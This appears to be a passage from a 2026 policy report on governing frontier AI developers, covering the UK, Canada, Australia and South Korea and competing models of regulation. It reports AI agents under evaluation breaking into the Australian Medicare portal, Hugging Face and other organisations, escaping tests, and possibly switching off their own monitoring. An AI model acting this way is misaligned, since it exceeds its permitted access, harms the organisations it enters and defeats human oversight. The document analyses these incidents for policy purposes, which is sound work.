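The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought abolishing DSIT was a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop concedes that the department struggled for influence at first, but argues that Burnham should have given it more backing. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and this one came just after DSIT had settled. DSIT could consider AI together with digital services and other technologies, whereas the AI minister now has responsibilities in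 two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubts that the Cabinet Office will get the civil service to adopt AI faster, since the digital service had trouble changing other departments when it was based there.

Onwurah's September letter gives a small example of the problem. She asked Narayan about the break-in at Hugging Face and about Clifford. McDonald, in another department, answered the questions about Clifford and told her that Narayan would deal with AI safety separately.

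The departments that replaced DSIT also inherited its conflicts of interest. The Cabinet Office now hosts AISI, writes AI strategy and promotes the use of AI across government, so it still needs the companies' goodwill while it decides whether to regulate them. BIST, whose main purpose is growth, has taken over the unit that may have to advise blocking an investment. But AISI is now closer to the prime minister, which may give its warnings more weight.

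Parliament has had to adjust too. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that Byrne asked Reynolds on the day of the announcement for details of his department's new remit and budget. His committee had also asked to meet AISI in July. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the request went unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The committee then called AISI to give evidence on 13 October. AISI is a public body spending public money, so MPs can reasonably expect a faster answer.

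### The calls for an AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. When Narayan took office in September 2025, an AI bill was still on its way, according to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*. By the following April, he was citing the policy of regulating AI at the point of use when asked about dangerous systems.

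Byrne's committee, which now covers science as well as business, has since asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but they set different thresholds for what counts as unsafe and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking out.

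The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with legal powers to:

- require independent checks of companies' safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or forbid a model's release;
- suspend a service whose risks nobody can control.

Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This separation is the plan's main strength, because AISI could keep its scientific relationship with the companies while another body issued the orders. Companies might still tell AISI less if the regulator could use the testers' findings. The power over testing would also cover accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI could move such tests abroad, where a British order would have little effect.

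Ministers' language has become much stronger since the spring. On 12 October Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. Officials would also look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses.

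IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in the announcement. She noted that even the duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as a hospital whose systems an agent had entered, and not on the agent's developer. Her criticism is fair, because a hospital can report a break-in, but only the developer can explain why its agent did it and whether anyone was watching.

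On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and could soon cause significant harm. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) had warned him the day before that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute was not certain of this. A year earlier it had published findings without policy recommendations, but now the prime minister was using its judgment to argue for new controls. Later that week an interviewer asked Narayan about possible human extinction, and he said he was "incredibly worried about it", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

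Burnham's main proposal was a "Manchester compact" on AI between members of the G20 group of large economies. Britain leads the group in 2027, and he wants members to sign the compact at a summit that November. President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", so the United States, which has most of the leading developers, may refuse. Even if every member signed, the compact would probably not bind companies in Britain until Parliament passed a law to give it effect.

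## What Canada, Australia and South Korea can require of a foreign company

Most governments have less to bargain with than Britain, which has Google DeepMind in London and a testing institute, AISI, that developers chose to work with. In 2026 Canada and Australia each had to question OpenAI about a decision its staff in California had already made. South Korea had passed a law in advance, but its science ministry had hardly begun to use it.

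### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, an education assistant and five students at the local secondary school. OpenAI came forward afterwards and said its staff had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account but had not told the police.

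OpenAI had flagged the account by June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. The fullest description of what happened next comes from British Columbia's later lawsuit, whose claims no court has tested. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers who read the chats thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet their "higher threshold" for a "credible and imminent" threat. The company deactivated the account, but the attacker carried on with a second one. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived severe gunshot wounds, said twelve employees had argued for contacting the Canadian authorities.

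OpenAI said it had wanted to respect the user's privacy. This concern is reasonable, because a company that reported every violent conversation would report many harmless people, such as novelists and unhappy teenagers. But if the province is right, OpenAI's reviewers had already read these chats and decided that this user was different. OpenAI seems not to have reported the user because it didn't consider the threat "imminent". A company that waits for an imminent threat will miss people who plan slowly, and this attack came eight months later. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU also allowed, but did not require, it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

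### What the minister could demand

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of AI and digital innovation, called in OpenAI's representatives for an explanation, but Canada had no AI statute that required them to answer his questions. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order some companies to hand over records and undergo an audit. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

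Other Canadian authorities had narrower powers. The federal privacy commissioner can compel documents, but works independently of ministers and would have examined whether OpenAI had handled personal information lawfully, not whether it should have phoned the police. OpenAI gave the attacker's chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. These would show what the attacker had told ChatGPT, but investigators would need the company's internal messages to find out why its leaders overruled the reviewers.

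Solomon did have informal influence. Later in February, OpenAI wrote to him that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police and would have reported this account under the new criteria. In April Sam Altman apologised for the company's failure to notify the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". Solomon told CityNews that Canada's AI Safety Institute was working with OpenAI to assess its safety protocols and that "all options are on the table".

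OpenAI therefore changed its policy within weeks, without a legal order. The change was unusually easy to get because eight people had died and the remedy required little of the company. But OpenAI wrote the new criteria itself and could tighten them again without Solomon's consent.

### British Columbia's lawsuit in San Francisco

On 21 September the province and the local school district sued OpenAI, several related entities and Altman personally in the US district court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists negligence, liability for a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" among the claims. The plaintiffs want punitive damages, the cost of the emergency response and of a new school, and an order requiring safety changes to ChatGPT.

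Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, gave two reasons for suing in California. She said OpenAI had known in California that something serious was happening in the chats, and that a case there might improve safety across the industry. Lawyers for the victims' families, who had begun suing there in April, also chose California because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because the province's law often prevents parents from recovering anything for the wrongful death of a child.

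The provincial government had asked OpenAI for the attacker's chats, and the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If the case reaches discovery, a judge can order OpenAI to produce them, along with the reviewers' recommendation and the leaders' reply. The lawsuit could thus give British Columbia records that Solomon could not demand as a minister. OpenAI may first argue that the case belongs in a Canadian court. Its San Francisco headquarters would make that argument awkward, although American judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to a local one's.

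The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have, but the police would have needed grounds to act on chats from the previous June, and nobody knows what they would have done. The province must also show that OpenAI had a duty to call. The law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. In 1976 California's Supreme Court imposed such a duty on psychotherapists whose patients pose a serious danger to others. Extending it to a chatbot company would be new, though a company that reads a user's chats and then bans the user knows far more about that user than most businesses know about a customer.

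The claim of aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against Twitter under a federal terrorism law, because merely letting terrorists use the site did not amount to knowingly helping with an attack. British Columbia alleges more active help, claiming that ChatGPT reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts and that OpenAI instructed the model in written guidelines to "assume best intentions" without asking users what they intended.

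Sharma has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies accountable for crimes arising from their technology. Such a law would punish a company after an attack, but it would not by itself specify which users the company must report.

### The Australian Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating the model, and the agent was searching for answers to its task. The agent opened non-public statistics, but OpenAI said it opened no personal health records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August while reviewing past incidents after the break-in at Hugging Face. It emailed a publicly available address on 10 September (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, The Straits Times,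 2026), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public later that month.

OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, appeared before Parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney and began with an apology. Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the committee, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

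Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, and said it had waited to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. That admission is also embarrassing for the Australian government, especially as Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated".

Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, Kwon replied that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The quoted answer leaves unclear who made the decision and whether any director knew of it. Altman, who might have been able to say, declined to appear. The government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

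OpenAI said it now monitors models in real time during training tests and sounds an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. The faster warning is welcome, but the incident suggests that OpenAI had become better at noticing break-ins but still could not prevent them all.

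The company was also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. It told Australians that it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It also said it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

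An Australian parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, and either house can punish a refusal as contempt, but a summons has little force against someone in California. Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator who chairs a separate inquiry into AI and data centres, said she had summoned Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but Al Bayan's *تحقيق أسترالي مع «أوبن إيه.آي» و«أنثروبيك»* reports her spokesman as saying that the two men had received written requests to appear.

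AI developers still have a reason to appear before Australia's parliament. They want Australia to relax its copyright law so that they can train models on books and music, and they cannot easily ask parliament for that while ignoring its questions. The government also has a reason to be gentle with them, because it wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

By the time of the hearing, the government had set up a task force to investigate the breaches and begun a review of its own computer security. It was also considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which Kwon said OpenAI would support. Australia's existing reporting duties fall mostly on the victim of a hack or on an organisation that has lost personal data, not on the intruder. If developers had been required to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the government would have known by early September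 at the latest. Such a duty would not have prevented the June breach, and it would work only if the company looked for breaches.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it, and can demand documents and issue orders. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

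The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies offering generative AI, such as chatbots, must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. Companies offering "high-impact" AI must have a plan for managing its risks, protect users, keep records and arrange human oversight. High-impact AI covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, nuclear power, hiring and lending, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

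The third category matters most for frontier AI companies. Developers of very large systems must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the ministry. To fall into this category, a system must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad effect on basic rights. When the Act took effect, the government said that no model anywhere had reached the standard, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*. This was doubtful, because outside researchers had already estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the computing threshold several times over.

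A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* sets out:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million);
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over three months;
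- an earlier fine for disobeying an order from the ministry.

The South Korean government thought in January that OpenAI and Google met the criteria, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

The representative submits safety results, asks the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's safety measures for such systems. 이 (2026), a lawyer, points out in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that if the representative breaks the law in doing this work, the law treats the breach as the company's own. None of these tasks requires the representative to know how the company made a decision. 곽 (2026), in *쿠팡처럼 외국 빅테크만 빠져나갈라… AI기본법 역차별 우려*, reports a fear in the Korean industry that representatives will merely pass messages to head office.

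*One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticises the requirement for singling out foreign companies. The objection is weak because the ministry can already reach Korean companies at their Korean addresses.

### Investigations, fines and the grace period

Under Article 40 the ministry can investigate if it suspects a breach of the duties on labelling, safety or high-impact AI, or if someone complains of one. Officials can demand data, enter a company's offices and examine its records. If they confirm a breach, they can order the company to stop or correct it. Asia Economy reported that the ministry added this article on the day a parliamentary subcommittee considered the bill in November 2024, saying it would help with problems such as deepfake crimes. The subcommittee passed it without much discussion. ITIF worries that demands for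 data could become too broad and wants the ministry to limit them to what it needs to check compliance.

The penalties are a bigger weakness. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is what OpenAI was spending every hour on its search for past incidents. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is a flat 20 million won, even for repeat violations.

Lawyers and analysts also disagree about which offences the ministry can fine. ITIF and the Future of Privacy Forum, both writing before the Act took effect, list three: failing to notify users about AI, failing to appoint a representative and disobeying a corrective order. The law firm Cooley (2026) adds refusing an inspection. If the shorter list is right, a company could turn inspectors away without an immediate fine, and the ministry would have to find a breach without seeing the records that might prove it.

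The ministry has also promised not to use most of these powers for at least a year. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period covers investigations, corrective orders and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, compared the safety rules to a car's brakes and promised that South Korea would not apply any rule before other countries did, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*.

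By 7 August, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have registered a representative in South Korea (이, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*). The ministry already had working contacts with the others and planned to urge them to register. It also planned to meet foreign companies before the end of the year. In November the national AI strategy committee decided that the government should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee could use that process to raise the fines.

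### Getting the record and changing the decision

The table compares what each public body could do about a decision made inside a foreign AI company.

| Public body | Could it obtain the internal record? | Could it change the decision? | What it had obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI minister | Only if the company agreed | Only by persuasion | Looser criteria for reporting users, which OpenAI wrote |
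| British Columbia, as a plaintiff | Yes, if its lawsuit reaches discovery | A judge could order changes to ChatGPT | A refusal to share the chats, by September |
| Australia's Parliament | It can demand documents, but with little force abroad | No, though it can pass a law for future cases | An apology and a promise of faster warnings, by October |
| South Korea's science ministry | Yes, if it suspects a breach of the Act, though enforcement abroad is hard | It can order a correction, backed by a small fine | One registered representative, by August |

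South Korea's powers might not have covered the decision about Tumbler Ridge, although they look the strongest of the three countries' in law. If OpenAI's reviewers had flagged a user in Busan and its leaders had decided not to call the Korean police, OpenAI would have had to label the ChatGPT conversation as generative AI, but the labelling rules would not have required it to report the user. The conversation would probably not have counted as high-impact AI. The ministry could have asked for the internal record only if the model fell under the safety duty for very large systems, and its position is that no model meets the standard for that duty. If the ministry abandoned that position, deaths would justify an exception to the grace period.

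The Medicare breach would fit the Act better, because an agent escaping a test is the kind of safety incident that developers of very large systems must monitor. But the ministry would face the same obstacle with the threshold, and its inspectors could not enter an office in San Francisco.

A foreign government's best leverage is usually its control over access to its market. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator announced a suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of privacy law. The suspension mattered far more to the company than a $20,000 fine. The science ministry could also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, but it would hesitate to do this to ChatGPT because the order would harm Korean users and businesses that depend on it. The EU can more often avoid choosing between a small fine and a suspension because its fines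 rise with a company's worldwide turnover.

None of these powers helps a government that does not know a decision has been made. Canadian officials learned of OpenAI's decision after the shooting, and Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months late. Requiring companies to report break-ins would deal with the Australian problem with little loss of privacy. A duty to report dangerous users is harder to write, because the police would receive private conversations from many people who were never going to hurt anyone.

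Australians may yet learn who decided to wait before telling their government if California's lawsuit, which also cites the Australian breaches, reaches discovery.

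## The arguments over where the line should lie

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had got into an Australian government health portal, but did not tell the government until 10 September. People who think this was too slow disagree about the remedy. Some would let the company improve its own procedures and let the courts deal with any damage. Others want a legal deadline for reporting break-ins, or a law requiring the company to put a particular executive in charge of such reports. A few want a public representative on the board, who might have heard about the breach in August.

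### Leaving leadership to owners and boards

One argument for restraint is that officials have less at stake in a company's decisions than its shareholders do. If a board chooses the wrong chief executive, the shareholders lose money, and the directors at least knew the candidates. An official who makes the same mistake loses little and may have political reasons for preferring one candidate. A company that officials treat unfairly also cannot switch governments as easily as a customer can switch between competing companies. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, the Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours.

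The Cato Institute adds a constitutional argument. People use AI models to write, research and argue, and the First Amendment protects much of that activity. Officials who can hold back dangerous models could also hold back ones they find "too woke". Cato reports that the FTC already intends to act against AI companies if it considers a model's ideological bias a deceptive practice.

Another argument is that control over development may not work even if the officials in charge are honest. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate how people use AI domestically, but doubts that traditional regulation can do much about the development of the most capable systems worldwide, partly because compliance is hard to verify. If he is right, officials who made an American company's board slow development might only help its foreign competitors.

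But owners do not pay for all the harm their company does. Hugging Face had no vote on how OpenAI tested its agents. Supporters of government restraint can answer that victims may sue, which works for a break-in but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Some opponents of regulating development also distrust lawsuits as a remedy. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that if the creators of general-purpose models were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded lawyers could build them. He wanted governments instead to regulate high-risk applications in fields such as health care and criminal justice.

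### Regulating models and conduct

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether its developer's chief executive is wise or reckless. On this view, the law should set conditions for building and releasing such a model, and officials don't need to judge who runs the company.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how these conditions could tighten in steps. Companies would at first notify the government before a very large training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval. They would also protect their models from theft, report how they use their largest data centres and share the results of safety tests. In the end, a regulator could block a model's release until independent testers were satisfied. The government would enforce these rules by allowing only companies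 that accepted oversight to buy enough chips to train a frontier model.

Belfield also answers Koonin's doubts about verification, at least for very large training runs. He estimates that by 2030 one run could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. An auditor could send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor would not need to see what it was computing. This check would work only in countries that let auditors in.

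An alternative to special rules for AI models is to rely on general laws on conduct, such as the law against fraud, which applies whatever technology the fraudster uses. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, the policy analyst Dean Ball distinguishes this approach from both rules for models and rules for each use of AI. California is using general laws of this kind against OpenAI.

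Lawmakers who write special rules for some AI models must decide which ones to cover, and most have set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. In September 2024, the month of Belfield's paper, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer after a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Belfield had warned that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs.

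Lawmakers can fix part of the problem by making the threshold rise automatically. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, suggests covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. But a small model that computes for longer would still not be covered. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to build a frontier model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding one, or spending more computing power on each answer. The paper proposes keeping the thresholds as a first screen for models that might be highly capable, but not relying on them after training.

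### Regulating the company

By 2025 Ball had come to think that frontier AI law should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. He and Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which they wrote before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. The law might, for example, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators can follow that spending without knowing how anyone trains a model.

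Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks rather than drug makers. A drug maker can rarely make its pills more dangerous once they have left the factory. But problems inside a bank can make its product risky overnight, and the same is true of an AI system that its developer keeps running and updating.

Some dangers do not come from any one model. A careless company might let a foreign government steal a secret method for training powerful models. Or it might have one model that acts skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its tests, yet the two could be dangerous together.

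Supporters of covering companies by size also argue that rules that apply only once a model has shown dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company already covered because of its size would have less reason to avoid looking. It could report its findings at regular intervals, and lawyers would not have to argue over when an updated model counts as a new one.

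Other writers have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Goemans and colleagues have doubts about testing before release and cite DeepSeek's V3.2, which outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing up to 2.5 times as much text while working out its answers. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, fears that judging AI by its outputs will end in "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young", and wants policy to focus on who builds the models and controls the data and computing power.

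A company might try to avoid the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long known how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good solution to another problem, which is that rules for the largest companies would not cover the developers of cheap models that could become capable of great harm.

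The entity-based approach also leaves open how strict the rules should be. A law aimed at companies could require a few public reports, a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or inspections as constant as those at a nuclear power plant. Supporters of the approach can therefore disagree about nearly all the powers officials should have.

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence for overseeing more than a model's release, since OpenAI had not released the model. But a conduct rule requiring companies to watch their agents during dangerous tests would have covered it too. Regulating the company has a greater advantage over conduct rules for dangers that nobody has yet described well enough to write such a rule.

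### Giving the public a place inside the company

Regulators usually learn about a decision after the company has made it. A public director would read the same papers as the other directors and could object before the vote. This is the best argument for giving the government a role inside companies, and it is strongest for companies whose mistakes could harm people who own no shares. Supporters of such a role also want the public to receive some of the profits.

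China has tried a version of this since 2015 through special management shares, which governments elsewhere call golden shares. A state fund buys a small stake, usually 1%, in a technology group's main Chinese business, and the stake carries special rights over certain decisions, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). These rights can include a board seat or a veto over content, and they give the fund power that 1% of an ordinary vote would not. China's internet regulator ordered online news providers to adopt the system in 2017, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

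In April 2021, state investors gained the right to name one of three directors at a ByteDance company, according to Fast Company's *China's government is buying golden shares in Tencent and others* (2023). They chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official. In January 2023 a fund belonging to the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed Zhou Mo as a director. NZ Herald reports that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser.

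Outsiders seldom learn whether these directors have blocked anything. A student brief from GW Law describes the shares as giving the state control "or at least the option of it". China's experience shows that a government needs very little stock to gain a lasting voice in a company. That experience is poor evidence about safety, because the government's main purpose was to control what people read and watch.

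The Trump administration also holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited by Fortune (2026). According to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, officials acquired them under the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor factories, and by turning government loans into shares. The rights that come with these stakes vary a good deal, as the table shows.

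| Stake | Size | What the government can do | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, in a ByteDance company (2021) | About 1% | Name one of three directors | It named a party official |
| China, in an Alibaba subsidiary (2023) | 1% | Use special rights over some decisions | The subsidiary appointed a new director |
| United States, in U.S. Steel (2025) | One golden share | Veto plant closures and some other decisions | It stopped the company closing a plant in Illinois |
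| United States, in Intel (2025) | About 9.9% | Vote its shares, usually as Intel's board recommends; no board seat | Trump cited the deal as a possible model for AI companies |

The government got its U.S. Steel share as part of approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It got its Intel stake by converting grants into shares. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met with Trump and kept his job. Trump therefore pressured Intel's leadership before the government owned any of the company, and afterwards he had no board seat through which to continue.

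Similar ideas for AI companies range from a small financial stake to shared control. In July 2026, OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of the company. A person familiar with the matter said that month that Anthropic had held no such talks. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the president later told TIME "I might" when asked about buying into OpenAI and Anthropic.

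Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more oversight. His bill would give the public half of each AI company with annual sales above $200 million through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). An independent commission would hold the shares and use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The government would also get as many board seats as the other owners, Fortune (2026) reported. Roll Call thinks the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes it but concedes that it appeals even to some conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

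The senator's office expects the fund to pay every American $1,000 a year. That would cost about $340 billion a year, nearly 5% of the fund. The AI developers pay small dividends or none, and OpenAI's projections show large losses. The commission might therefore have to sell shares, which would reduce its voting power, or press the companies to make money faster. Because the fund would pay voters when profits rise, it is poorly suited to keeping the companies cautious.

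Opponents point to what governments have done with their stakes elsewhere. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, gives three European examples. The strongest is Renault, where France temporarily raised its holding from 15% to almost 20% in 2015 to defeat a plan to keep one vote per share. The company's board had backed the plan, and the French state, as a long-term shareholder, stood to gain double votes if the plan failed. But France used ordinary shares and a law on voting rights, not a golden share, and it agreed that December to limit its votes on most matters.

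R Street's other examples are weaker. It blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's stake in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where broadband succeeded. But the Swedish and Norwegian governments also own large parts of their countries' leading telecoms companies. R Street also describes French and German leaders bargaining over which country's workers would lose jobs when the Airbus A380 ran more than two years late. That interference was costly, though R Street accepts that Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing.

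Belfield proposes a joint project instead of a seat on the board. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would train the most advanced models together at highly secure sites. The project would begin as a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining private projects. Several countries would share authority, and the partners would no longer have to race one another. But the partners would also lose the competitors and the outside regulator who might have noticed their mistakes.

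### Whether bad governance causes harm

People who want to regulate how AI companies are run assume that better governance would prevent some accidents. At OpenAI, someone with clear responsibility for suspicious traffic might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The best counterargument is that Anthropic's agents also broke into real organisations, so both companies may simply have built something that nobody yet knows how to contain.

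Research on banks gives some support to the idea that governance matters. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, found that American banks with strong and independent risk managers before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012), by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, found that banks with the most shareholder-friendly boards did worse during the crisis. The first result does not prove that the risk managers made the difference, because cautious banks may be more likely to hire strong ones. Still, the two studies together suggest that a regulator should care more about who can challenge a risky decision than about how well a board serves its investors.

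There are too few frontier AI companies for a study of the same kind. Researchers could more practically count near misses inside each company before and after it changed its controls, for instance by staffing its monitoring at night. That would require all the companies to count incidents the same way, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet do.

### Whether officials can judge in time

No ministry could have investigated Sam Altman's dismissal in the five days it lasted. Technical questions also take time to answer, and Britain's AISI didn't have enough time to finish testing two of Anthropic's models.

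Officials can decide in advance what will make them act. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall by an amount that people set while they were calm. American banking law has similar triggers. If a bank's core capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators must normally take it over within 90 days, without having to judge whether its chief executive is competent.

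An institution can meet a numerical threshold and still be in danger. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days in 2023, while its reported capital was still far above the minimum. AI regulators have no agreed threshold, but some events are clear enough to serve as a trigger for regulatory action, such as an AI agent switching off its own monitoring.

Another way to save time is to rely on people who already understand the technology. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join. It would write and enforce binding rules, and a company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. *Liability for misuse of models* summarises Ball's proposal for government-licensed private certifiers, which would offer developers some protection from lawsuits. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht worries that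 if a government leaves daily supervision to private bodies, it will have less reason to keep its own experts and will be unable to step in later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it. If checking regularly took longer, officials would need either the power to delay a release or rules that made delay unnecessary. Governments could also rehearse by giving a team the documents from a past release, allowing it only the time the company had, and comparing its judgment with what later happened.

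### Whether politicians would misuse the power

Those who expect officials to abuse their oversight powers point mainly to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A federal judge found that officials had punished the company for its speech, although an appeals court upheld part of the punishment. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models without specifying its criteria. ARI is an advocacy group that wants more federal regulation, so it does not object to government intervention in general.

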